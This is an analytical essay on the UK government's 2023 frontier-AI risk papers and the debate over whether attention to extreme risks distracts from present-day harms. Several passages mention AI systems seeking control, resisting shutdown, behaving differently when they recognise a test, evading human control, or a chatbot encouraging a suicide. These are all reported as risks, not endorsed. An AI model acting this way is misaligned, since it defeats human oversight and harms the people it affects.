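The government listed "intelligence assessments" among Annex B's sources but did not identify which judgements depended on them. Readers cannot tell whether the 25 to 35 per cent chance given for full automation of hacking came from secret reports, published research or a discussion among officials. There are good reasons to keep intelligence secret, and there may be good reasons not to publish a detailed route to a biological weapon. But secret evidence can be wrong or misread, and outsiders cannot correct it.

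A Turing study by Janjeva and colleagues, which used openly available literature and interviews, reached conclusions similar to Annex B's about amplified risks and the physical barriers to making weapons. This suggests that those conclusions did not depend on secret information. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the interviewees worked for the government, and both DSIT and the Turing study cited the experiment by Soice and colleagues.

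Scoring the forecasts against what happened is a better check, because it doesn't require access to the sources. But this works only where the government gave a probability, and the government gave none in Annex B's paragraph on weapon instruction. It wrote there that barriers to making chemical, biological and radiological weapons had been falling, and that generative AI "could accelerate this trend".

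## Did the papers give too little weight to present-day harms?

The discussion paper gave present-day harms plenty of space but neglected several important ones, with almost nothing on the environment, copyright or surveillance, and little on jobs. Annex A was intended to cover the future. The best-known complaint that the government was neglecting present harms was about the summit, and the most thorough, from a House of Lords committee, was about government policy as a whole.

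### The letter about the summit

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals called the event "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. Three groups coordinated the letter: Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI; the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online; and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions.

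In the full text, which the TUC published, the signatories complained that the government had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI. They thought the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that for many millions of people, the harms of AI "are felt in the here and now".

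The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Mozilla. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* also lists union federations from around the world, the largest of which represents 191 million workers. Two of the individual signatories had recently advised the government. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired its AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government had disbanded both the council and the board that summer and autumn.

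The count of signatories is slightly imprecise. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, a press release by Cantwell-Corn, first refers to more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners" and then to more than 100 organisations. The union membership totals also overlap because national federations belong to international ones, and the unions signed rather than their individual members. The coalition was still unusually broad.

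The letter does not mention the government's papers, which had come out a few days earlier. It quotes a prediction that AI will "fundamentally alter" how people live and work. The signatories attributed this prediction to the summit, but it also appears in the first sentence of the discussion paper. Their examples of harm are still a useful test of the paper.

| Harm in the letter | What the discussion paper has on it |
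|---|---|
| Dismissal by algorithm | Nothing, though it mentions bias in recruitment |
| Unfair profiling of people who want loans | Names lending as a field where biased decisions can have profound consequences |
| Biometric surveillance | One mention of surveillance, as a possible result of weak competition |
| Predictive policing | Nothing |
| Artists squeezed out | Nothing |
| A few technology companies gaining more power | Two paragraphs, among the cross-cutting risk factors |

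DSIT handled lending and market power reasonably well and the other present-day harms badly. Many of these harms come from specialised systems, which its definition of frontier AI excluded.

Present-day harms from AI can be very large. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said British public bodies' use of AI and automated decisions was already "exposing citizens to error and bias on a massive scale". She gave no figures, but in the Science Media Centre collection Nicole Wheeler cited two cases from abroad, neither of which involved frontier AI. An algorithm used to detect benefit fraud in Michigan falsely accused more than 30,000 people in two years, and one in Australia accused around 400,000.

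Some experts defended the summit's narrow scope. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, Alina Patelli, a computer scientist at Aston University, thought the government had been wise to limit the event to 100 participants. Wheeler said that nobody could cover every safety issue in two days, and that it made sense to concentrate on issues that had "emerged suddenly after being relatively neglected". This is a good defence of a short meeting, but it would be weaker for a paper, because a paper can be made longer to cover more issues.

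### What the critics found missing

Four academics in the first Science Media Centre collection made complaints that can be checked against the papers.

Kerry McInerney objected to pushing bias and misinformation aside as "mere 'social harms'". The complaint was probably aimed at Sunak, and it does not fit the discussion paper well. In that paper, the UK government wrote that discrimination caused by a biased model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the system is doing something its developers did not intend. Alignment is the central research problem in the paper's section on loss of control, so the government was treating bias as part of AI safety.

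McInerney also wanted any conversation about AI safety to deal with how AI could worsen "forms of political and economic inequality", and the paper does worse on this point. DSIT mentioned inequality only as a source of biased data. It did not discuss whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, although it cited a chapter by two economists on AI and income distribution. Annex A has a little more, in a scenario about job losses where workers who can oversee AI models do well and inequality grows.

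Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the lack of attention to the environment "a huge oversight". He was right that the papers had very little on it. DSIT mentioned carbon emissions only as an analogy, to explain that AI companies might spend too little on safety because, like polluters, they do not pay for all the damage they cause. The same reasoning applies directly to the electricity that AI companies use, but DSIT did not say so. In Annex A, GO-Science acknowledged near the start that energy use deserved more consideration, but wrote only one sentence about the possible environmental effects of AI's growing energy needs. Whether the oversight was "huge" depends on how much AI damages the environment, and neither Mittelstadt nor the papers gave an estimate.

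Jonathan Aitken, an AI expert at the University of Sheffield, noticed a "lack of focus on education" in both the speech and the report, but Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey said in the same collection that Sunak had stressed the importance of education. Aitken's criticism of the discussion paper is fair but not very serious, because education is mainly a remedy and DSIT was describing risks. DSIT did call better media literacy "crucial". It also gave a reason to doubt that this would be enough, citing an experiment in which people could tell a large model's text from human writing only about 52 per cent of the time.

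Aitken also complained that the report had missed inequality within the AI industry, which he said white men still dominated. The discussion paper does not cover this. DSIT attributed bias in models mostly to their training data, and so gave little weight to the choices of the people who build them. Among the articles it cited for this explanation was "Moving beyond 'algorithmic bias is a data problem'" by Sara Hooker, who had also reviewed the draft.

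Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton thought the report concentrated too much on large language models. He pointed to lawsuits against Facebook over its effect on young adults' mental health, and to the energy demands of AI technologies that do little for the poorest people. He declared that he helps run a company working on AI and decarbonisation. DSIT's closest match to his Facebook example was a sentence, under loss of control, saying that recommendation algorithms increase the consumption of extremist content.

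The main text of the discussion paper has nothing on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This may be the worst omission, and nobody in the collection mentioned it. In the same month as the paper, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, published a report on how people were already using AI to make them.

DSIT could answer all such complaints by pointing to its disclaimers. It wrote in the introduction that there were "many risks we omit", and in the section on societal harms that its selection was "not to downplay the importance of others", which it repeated almost word for word in the section on misuse. DSIT was honest about the omissions, but the disclaimers don't explain why it chose some harms over others.

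Two of the four critics also thought that the papers, even if they left out something important, had moved in the right direction. Mittelstadt had expected the summit to concentrate on "far-fetched long-term risks" and was relieved to find more in the papers about known, near-term ones. Ramchurn saw a shift away from existential risk, and worried about misinformation in the coming British and American elections. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds shared that worry and welcomed the government's focus on nearer-term risks.

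### A word count

One might expect DSIT to have written much less about present-day harms if it had given them too little weight. The web version has about 4,000 words of running text and bullet points under the three risk headings, excluding headings, captions and notes and counting each hyphenated word as one.

| Heading | Words | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal harms | About 1,250 (31%) | The information environment (540), bias (460), jobs (190) | Environmental damage, copyright, predictive policing |
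| Misuse | About 1,550 (39%) | Cyber attacks (750), biological and chemical weapons (390), disinformation (360) | AI-generated child abuse images, surveillance by governments |
| Loss of control | About 1,210 (30%) | Systems that seek control (800), people handing it over (240) | Extinction, any estimate of how likely loss of control is |

The totals also include the introductory sentences under each heading, so the figures for separate topics add up to slightly less.

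Societal harms and loss of control got almost the same amount of space. By this measure the charge of neglect is wrong, except perhaps about jobs. DSIT wrote about 190 words on how AI might affect jobs, half of what it wrote on biological and chemical weapons and less than 5 per cent of the total. Some of those words are reassuring, such as the observation that technology has historically reduced the need for people to do dangerous work. The unions that signed the open letter could reasonably have complained about this.

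The result depends on how the categories are defined. DSIT treated false information as a societal harm when people spread it by accident and as misuse when they spread it on purpose. If both counted as societal harms, that category would rise to 40 per cent and misuse would fall to 30 per cent.

The headings also do not separate present harms from future ones. Much of the section on jobs is about what might happen. Under misuse, DSIT reported that criminals were already using AI to impersonate people's trusted contacts and steal their passwords. Even the section on loss of control includes medical algorithms that had already misdiagnosed patients. Anyone measuring how much DSIT wrote about present-day harms would have to sort the paper sentence by sentence, and two people doing this would probably disagree.

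A bigger problem with counting words is that the space a paper gives to a risk doesn't show how serious the paper considers it. A disputed idea takes more explaining than a familiar one. A paper with 1,000 words on why an asteroid will not hit the Earth and 100 words on floods would not be treating asteroids as the greater danger. At least seven sentences in the section on loss of control report doubts about the risk, and a word count includes them all as attention to it.

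It is also unclear how much space each harm should have received. DSIT could have allocated space by how many people a harm was already affecting, how bad it might become, how certain it was, or how little readers knew about it. Going by the number of people affected would favour bias and fraud, while going by potential severity would favour loss of control. People who disagree about the paper's balance often disagree about which of these criteria matters most, and measuring the space given to each harm more carefully would not resolve that.

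How specifically DSIT described a harm may be a better guide to emphasis than how much it wrote. In the section on societal harms, it said that AI had been "nudging users towards harmful actions". The note to that sentence cites a news story about a man who ended his life after a chatbot "encouraged" him to do so. This is probably the gravest harm to one person in the paper, but a reader who skips the notes would miss it. In the section on loss of control, DSIT spent three sentences on the companion chatbot that Gizmodo mocked, so it described a hypothetical risk of manipulation more fully than a death that had already happened.

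The section on bias is similar. DSIT wrote that biased decisions in recruitment, lending and healthcare "can have profound consequences", but described no person or group who had suffered them. The Michigan and Australian cases would have made the point better, though neither involved frontier AI. This vagueness supports McInerney's worry about pushing bias aside better than the heading does.

### What GO-Science left to others

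Annex A is easier to judge because the UK government explained its choice there. GO-Science wrote that mitigating the risks "seen today" was very important, but that it would not discuss them in detail because good publications already covered them. Its list of these publications, in paragraph 81, names eight bodies, including Parliament, the Alan Turing Institute, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD.

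GO-Science did summarise present-day harms in three paragraphs, mentioning job losses, deeper inequality and disputes over intellectual property. It also explained that a model trained on large amounts of British and American internet text can absorb too much misogynistic, ageist and white supremacist material, and that current models amplify such biases.

It then argued that finding out what works against present harms also prepares a government for later ones, because future risks will include more acute versions of today's. For example, an office that sets up a good way for people to challenge an automated decision will still need it when a more powerful system makes the decisions. GO-Science concluded that focusing on unpredictable future risks, at the expense of clear near-term ones, "would be inefficient".

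The argument is sound, but it does not cover dangers that have no close counterpart today. Making a chatbot less prejudiced probably teaches engineers little about how to stop a system that is trying to avoid being switched off. GO-Science allowed for this by claiming only that present work would help with "some" future risks.

The warning against focusing on future risks applies only if the focus comes "at the expense of" present harms, and GO-Science did not say that this was happening. The warning is therefore consistent with publishing a paper about future risks, though a critic might still find it odd there. Whether attention to extreme risks causes such neglect is a separate question, but one short paper on the future, published alongside another whose first heading is societal harms, is little evidence that it does.

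### The Lords committee's verdict

The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, gave a fuller judgement three months after the summit in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), published on 2 February. The committee had heard from 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. Its specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist whom GO-Science had also thanked in Annex A.

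The committee looked about three years ahead. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 1,000 people in the UK and cause tens of billions of pounds of damage, and judged that this was unlikely in that time but "cannot be ruled out". It was much more dismissive of existential risk, which it defined as a global threat to human life, and thought wider concerns about this were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

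The committee still disagreed with some critics who thought the government worried too much. It was alarmed that nobody had agreed on warning signs for a catastrophe. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told it that such signs were well understood for pandemics but not for AI. The committee thought it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few companies and wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, which was stricter than anything DSIT had proposed.

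IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* blurred the distinction between catastrophic and existential risk. It reported a recurring theme that the debate had been too focused on "catastrophic risks", but the committee had said this about existential risk. The committee had also called the lack of warning signs for catastrophe a "blind spot" that needed immediate attention.

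The three years will end in February 2027. By early December 2026 no publicly known AI disaster had come close to the committee's definition of a catastrophe, so its forecast looks likely to come true. Its refusal to rule out catastrophe also looks sensible, because AI models had by then broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The dispute over loss of control continues. A later House of Lords Library briefing quotes the AI Security Institute's December 2025 finding that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving". The briefing adds that experts disagree about when, if ever, this will become a significant risk.

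The committee complained that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It based this on decisions made in 2023. In April ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce that would build up British AI and encourage its use. In September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. Meanwhile they disbanded the two advisory bodies that Goldstaub and Lawrence had belonged to. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the committee that the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

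Ministers and officials at least partly disagreed. McLean said the work was still balanced even if the public rhetoric had changed. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said the government had disbanded the advisory bodies because it needed to be more agile, but he hoped in future to "talk with equal emphasis about safety and innovation". Ian Hogarth, who led the taskforce, thought the government had to deal with threats to national security before it could really think about opportunities.

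Spending is a better guide to a government's priorities than the length of its papers, and the sums in the committee's report give mixed evidence. The AI Safety Institute was to get about £400 million by the end of the decade. A competition for ideas to make AI fairer had £400,000, a thousandth as much, but it was one of several programmes, and research into trustworthy AI had other funding. The government had also announced up to £1.4 billion for computing power, so safety was not its largest commitment.

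This verdict only partly supported campaigners who were concerned about present-day harms, because the committee was at least as worried that Britain would miss the commercial benefits of AI. It asked for more attention to near-term risks, but also for "a more positive vision for the opportunities", which Amnesty International and the TUC had not requested when they wrote to Sunak.

The committee was more specific than DSIT about near-term risks. It wanted faster action on cyber attacks, terrorism, disinformation and child sexual abuse images, and better safeguards against discrimination and misuse of personal data. The Internet Watch Foundation had confirmed that realistic AI-generated abuse images were "happening right now". Lyric Jain, who heads a company that sells protection against disinformation, estimated that a Russian campaign to influence the 2016 American election had cost at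 least $10 million, and that anyone could now generate similar material for $1,000. Producing the material is only part of running a campaign, but even a much smaller saving would be worrying. The government declined to give details when the committee asked whether it was expanding its defences in these areas.

The committee did not blame the papers for any of this, and it drew on them for some of its evidence for paying more attention to near-term risks. It cited Annex B to support its view that the most immediate security threat came from making existing crimes easier, and it used the discussion paper as a source on the lack of commercial incentives for safety. It also agreed with DSIT's fairly calm account of jobs, judging that some disruption was likely but that sudden mass unemployment was not plausible.

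The government published its response on 2 May 2024. In her reply the same day, Stowell (2024), the committee's chair, welcomed ministers' agreement with the committee's overall approach. But she sharply criticised their work on copyright, a subject that the discussion paper had ignored and Annex A had covered only briefly. According to the UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, she called that work "inadequate and deteriorating". The committee believed that some technology companies were making a great deal of money from other people's work without permission, the kind of present-day harm that the artists in the open letter had in mind.

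Two weeks later Donelan (2024), the technology secretary, assured Stowell that the government was pursuing "a balanced strategic approach". She mentioned more than £100 million for AI innovation and regulation, and promised to keep working on copyright, where AI companies and rights holders had failed to agree on a voluntary code. She mostly described balancing safety with economic growth. The committee had asked about copyright, competition and research funding, and she did not mention biased decisions or workers who might lose their jobs.

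## Does attention to extreme risks draw attention away from present harms?

Experiments suggest that reading about extreme risks does not make people worry less about present harms. It is much less clear whether governments neglect present harms because they are busy with extreme ones. The British government shifted its attention towards extreme risks in 2023, but there is little evidence about what it would have done otherwise.

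### The complaint

Mike Cook, a computer scientist at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that talk of terrorism, chemical weapons and human extinction consisted of "emotive claims" that "only serve to distract us" from the harms AI was already causing. He was criticising Sunak's speech, not the papers. In the same collection of comments, Harish Tayyar Madabushi also said he thought the idea of an existential threat was diverting attention from real problems. But Cook thought that avoiding regulation would harm the public, while Tayyar Madabushi was glad that ministers were in no hurry to regulate.

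Critics had made this complaint before Sunak's speech. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of the journal Nature had already urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* describes a panel at the Royal Society that made a similar case on 25 October, the day before Sunak spoke. Ben Brooks, head of policy at the AI company Stability AI, said that the emphasis on frontier risks narrowed attention to "a small basket of speculative risks". He was more worried that AI would destroy competition. Gina Neff of Cambridge asked who would benefit if AI created new monopolies, and said the summit would not discuss this. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch and Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute were among those who raised the rights of workers who label data for AI systems.

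The panel identified important subjects that the summit was leaving out, but this does not show that extreme risks had displaced them. A government unaware of extreme risks might have ignored data labellers too. Computer Weekly gave its own example, the £100 million Frontier AI Taskforce, which concentrated on threats to public safety and global security.

Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* gives a fuller account of how attention to extreme risks might distract regulators. In it, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender listed harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They argued that AI companies put out unscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". As an example,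 they mentioned the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they called toothless.

The UK government noted in the discussion paper's section on loss of control that some people argue "a focus on risk distracts from present harms", and it recorded a similar worry in Annex A. It did not say in either paper whether the objection was right.

### What would have to be true

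Talk of extreme risks can distract from present harms only if the two concerns compete for the same limited resource, such as money, public attention or political will. It must also divert some of that resource from present harms.

| Condition | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The resource is limited | A department has a fixed budget for AI, or too few qualified staff | Spending on AI policy grows as interest in AI grows |
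| Both concerns draw on the same supply | The same officials, funders or committees handle both | Money for extreme risks comes from donors who would never have paid for work on bias |
| Talk of extreme risks moves the supply | Present harms lose staff, money or planned laws where such talk is loudest | Present harms do equally well there and in similar places with less such talk |

A minister's time is limited, but the share spent on AI can grow. An extra hour on extinction risk could therefore replace an hour on data protection or one on a subject outside AI, such as broadband.

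Suppose a newspaper runs 10 stories a month about the risks of AI, 8 of them about present harms. Extinction then becomes a popular subject, and the paper runs 30 stories a month, 12 of them about present harms. The share about present harms has halved, from 80 to 40 per cent, but the number of stories about them has risen by half. In general, if total attention grows by a factor of g and the share for present harms changes from s₀ to s₁, present harms get more attention whenever g × s₁ is greater than s₀.

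A rise in stories about present harms does not disprove the claim either. ChatGPT had increased public interest in AI, and the newspaper might have run 20 such stories without the talk of extinction. Testing the claim means comparing the coverage with what would have happened otherwise, which is very hard to know outside an experiment.

Funding raises the same difficulty. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Sunak's summit and the more than $600 million that went to the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, among its examples of the interest such risks have attracted. That money reduced funding for work on present harms only if it would otherwise have gone there. Government budgets are a better place to look for such a shift, because one department often funds both kinds of work.

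### An experiment with headlines

*AI and the falling sky* attributes the distraction to the "headline-grabbing nature" of existential risk. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a similar claim through three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

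Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate dangers, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

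People who read the headlines about existential risk thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the headlines also distracted them from immediate harms, they should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
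| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means the result would be surprising if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, they could expect three or four to pass by luck alone, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

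Six of the seven effects are positive, including the only one that clearly passes the adjusted test. Reading about extinction may have made people slightly more worried about ordinary harms, though the third experiment gave little support for this. People in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, which only just missed the threshold. It did not recur in the third experiment, but the participants in that experiment, none of whom were British, rated more statements. The one hint of distraction therefore came from the only experiment with British participants. It was probably chance, but someone should repeat the experiment in Britain.

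The ratings are also a limited test of whether extreme risks and present harms compete for attention, because someone can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten. Asking people to divide £100 between the two would be a stricter test. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, but their published test of the distraction claim relies on the separate ratings. Five headlines also provide little exposure compared with the months of coverage that people had in 2023.

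Above all, the experiments measured public opinion, while Hanna and Bender's complaint was about regulators. Voters' worries influence ministers, so the result has some bearing on policy. But ministers must choose which bill to introduce and which team to fund, and the participants faced no such choice. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding and regulatory attention.

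### What reporters and officials wrote about

Studies of news coverage and official reports come closer to the complaint, though they cannot establish cause and effect.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles about AI from news sites in six countries, including the UK. The articles dated from January 2022 to October 2024, a period that includes the months around the summit. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify the articles that described effects of AI and to sort the harmful effects into categories. The largest category was socioeconomic and environmental risk.

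This makes it hard to believe that talk of extinction took over the news. The totals do not show what reporters would have written without it, though, so it might still have taken some space from other subjects. The sample also leaves out much of the press. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls.

Official reports from American states suggest that a focus on AI's benefits could also draw attention away from present harms. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared the risks in reports by AI committees in 18 states with a list drawn from academic research, and found only a partial match. They also found that the committees usually discussed risks briefly and vaguely, and gave more emphasis to the benefits of AI.

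The study did not test the distraction claim, nor does it show why the committees wrote so little about risks. But it points to another possible explanation for the neglect of present harms, which is that officials are more interested in what AI could do for them. The same may have been true in Britain, where Sunak spent part of his speech promising to attract jobs and investment.

### The argument taken apart

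Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state the distraction argument precisely, using versions of it from newspapers and blogs. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms through four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

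They asked whether each effect was real, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Executives were prominent in the debate, but leaders of powerful industries usually are, and tobacco and energy companies had tended to play down risks rather than exaggerate them.

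Politicians have acted on present harms. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* treats the California legislature's passage of such a bill as a sign of how much political interest existential risk had attracted, though the veto suggests that this interest had limits.

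Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the argument was "largely unsupported". This seems right about the evidence they examined, but their reconstruction includes more claims than the argument needs, since one of the four effects would be enough. A critic who thinks ministers have limited time doesn't have to believe that doomsday talk attracts investors or that executives dominate the debate.

Most of their examples are also American. Some of their evidence is that interest in present harms held steady or grew, which does not show how much it would have grown without the attention to extreme risks. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, the group that received the $600 million. He is hardly a neutral judge of whether such groups are a distraction, though this does not make the analysis wrong.

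One defence of the Bletchley summit accepts that it emphasised existential risk, but holds that this was natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution. This works well as a defence of a two-day summit, but it doesn't cover what a government does at home for the rest of the year.

The best evidence for distraction in Britain is therefore still the change of direction that the House of Lords committee complained about, when ministers turned a taskforce for building up British AI into a safety institute and closed two advisory bodies. This was the kind of shift the critics had described, but the taskforce's new role displaced economic ambitions more clearly than it displaced work on bias or workers' rights.

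The philosopher Seth Lazar, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called the idea that attention is zero-sum "wrong on every level". A few lines later he said that whether one cause detracts from another is an empirical question, which is more defensible. He also argued that future risks might be morally more serious than present ones. If so, some distraction from present harms could be justified. A hospital that moves nurses from a minor injuries clinic to prepare for an epidemic neglects the clinic, but whether that is a mistake depends mostly on how likely the epidemic is.

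The same applies to AI, so much of the argument about attention is really the familiar disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Can the same work reduce both?

Many people think that work on one kind of risk helps with the other rather than competing with it. The UK government took this view in Annex A, where it presented work on today's risks as preparation for some future ones. It did so again in the discussion paper, where it treated bias as a kind of alignment problem and stressed the importance of investing in both alignment and ethics research.

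An essay in TIME suggests that independent audits, which had already uncovered bias in facial recognition, could also catch AI systems that try to escape human control. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI may make other existential risks worse. For example, false information could worsen a severe pandemic if it led people to refuse a vaccine.

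Lazar thought speculation about future risks could also help reduce present harms. In his view, algorithms have discriminated less than people once feared because researchers predicted the problem early and persuaded developers to act. This is plausible, but nobody can measure how much discrimination those warnings prevented.

People can defend either priority by arguing that it would also help with the other. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* regards the fear of extinction as misplaced, but contends that refocusing on present concerns would also counter longer-term existential risks. Someone worried about extinction could equally argue that strict controls on powerful models would reduce present harms.

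Critics can reply that present harms and extreme risks need remedies too different for work on one to address the other. A bank might build a model to avoid lending in poor neighbourhoods, and the model might do exactly what the bank intended. It would be unfair but not misaligned, and better alignment would only make it follow the bank's intentions more closely. The people harmed would need a law against the practice and a way to appeal.

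Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found a similar gap when they compared the manifestos of rival groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI will wipe out humanity, wants governments to be able to halt AI development worldwide. DAIR, where Hanna works, wants technology to be accountable to marginalised communities and thinks people should be free to refuse harmful systems. The study covered only one text from each camp, and both were chosen because they were manifestos, so it probably found more disagreement than there would be among ordinary researchers.

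Larger studies of the research literature have more mixed findings. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which covers 3,555 papers, identifies several problems that AI safety and AI ethics researchers share. However, ethics researchers have mostly dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers have tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports that more than 80 per cent of collaborations in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 stayed within one field.

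That separation weakens both sides of the argument. If the two groups rarely work together, safety research probably takes few people away from ethics projects, although the fields may still compete for grants and students. But discoveries in one field are also less likely to reach the other, so the mutual benefits may be smaller in practice than in theory.

Addressing present harms and addressing extreme risks overlap most in the powers a government needs and least in the technical work. A law that lets independent auditors into AI companies would help both an auditor checking whether a model treats women unfairly and one checking whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test, but the two would need different skills and run different experiments. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly rejected the distraction argument, accepted that there could be trade-offs in the technical work.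 Someone worried about present harms might want to remove biased and abusive material from training data, which might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Laws can also miss one kind of harm because of the systems they cover. Newsom made this point when he vetoed the Californian bill, which applied to the largest models. He thought smaller, specialised ones could prove equally disruptive or more so. An algorithm that wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud would fall outside such a law, however strictly the government enforced it.

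## Did the definition of "frontier AI" and the choice of experts tilt the papers?

The definition of "frontier AI" tilted the papers quite strongly, because it left out most of the single-purpose software already used to help decide who got a job interview, a loan or a benefit payment. The choice of experts probably mattered less. Many worked for AI companies and none came from a trade union or a civil liberties group, but several were sceptics, and there is no good public evidence that companies dictated what the government wrote.

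### How the government set the scope

The government had decided what the summit would be about before the papers came out. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit*, refers to a public question session on 2 October as upcoming, so officials had probably written most of it by then. They chose to focus on misuse and loss of control rather than misinformation, bias and mass automation, which they wrote were "best addressed by the existing international processes", such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, and by each country's own policies.

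This avoided duplication, but how well those harms were dealt with then depended on the other forums. For Britain, the introduction pointed to a March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, which relied on existing regulators. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired a House of Lords committee on AI, thought this approach would amount to "toothless exhortation".

Mike Cook of King's College London complained to the Science Media Centre that the reports and speeches kept using "AI safety" without an agreed meaning. The government had acknowledged this in the introduction and offered its own definition, "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", including psychological and economic harms. Under that definition, software that wrongly accuses people of fraud is a safety problem, but the summit was not going to discuss it.

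The discussion paper covers more kinds of harm than the summit did, but fewer kinds of AI. DSIT brought societal harms back into scope and put them first. The summit's organisers had allowed for "specific narrow AI" with dangerous abilities, but DSIT set narrow systems aside, apart from a few passages such as the one on biology tools.

GO-Science seems to have received the definition from elsewhere. It used the phrase "the government's chosen definition" in Annex A, and it had begun consulting experts in April, two months before Rishi Sunak announced the summit.

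### What the definition leaves out

An algorithm used in Michigan led to tens of thousands of people being falsely accused of benefit fraud. It would not have counted as frontier AI, however many people it harmed, because it did only one job.

If an official in 2023 had instead pasted benefit claims into ChatGPT and asked which looked suspicious, the same people might have faced the same false accusations, but frontier AI would have caused them. The definition sorts harms by the type of software involved, which matters little to someone who has lost their income.

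Governments can keep the distinction and still study both kinds of system. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper for a hearing that year, describes automated decision systems as "relatively simple tools" that make predictions to guide decisions in specific contexts. The committee thought they might fail in very different ways from frontier models, but it put both on the agenda for the same day.

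Kieran Zucker of the University of Leeds made the strongest objection to the definition's scope. He said that most of the risks of using frontier AI applied equally to task-specific systems, which were much more common and already on the market. He also noted that Sunak's examples in the speech were of task-specific systems.

Zucker was right about bias, mistakes and excessive trust. DSIT lent him some support by using narrow medical algorithms as examples of faulty AI. His point doesn't extend to systems that seek control, because an algorithm that scores benefit claims cannot make plans or deceive anyone. But he had said only "most" of the risks, so this exception doesn't really refute him.

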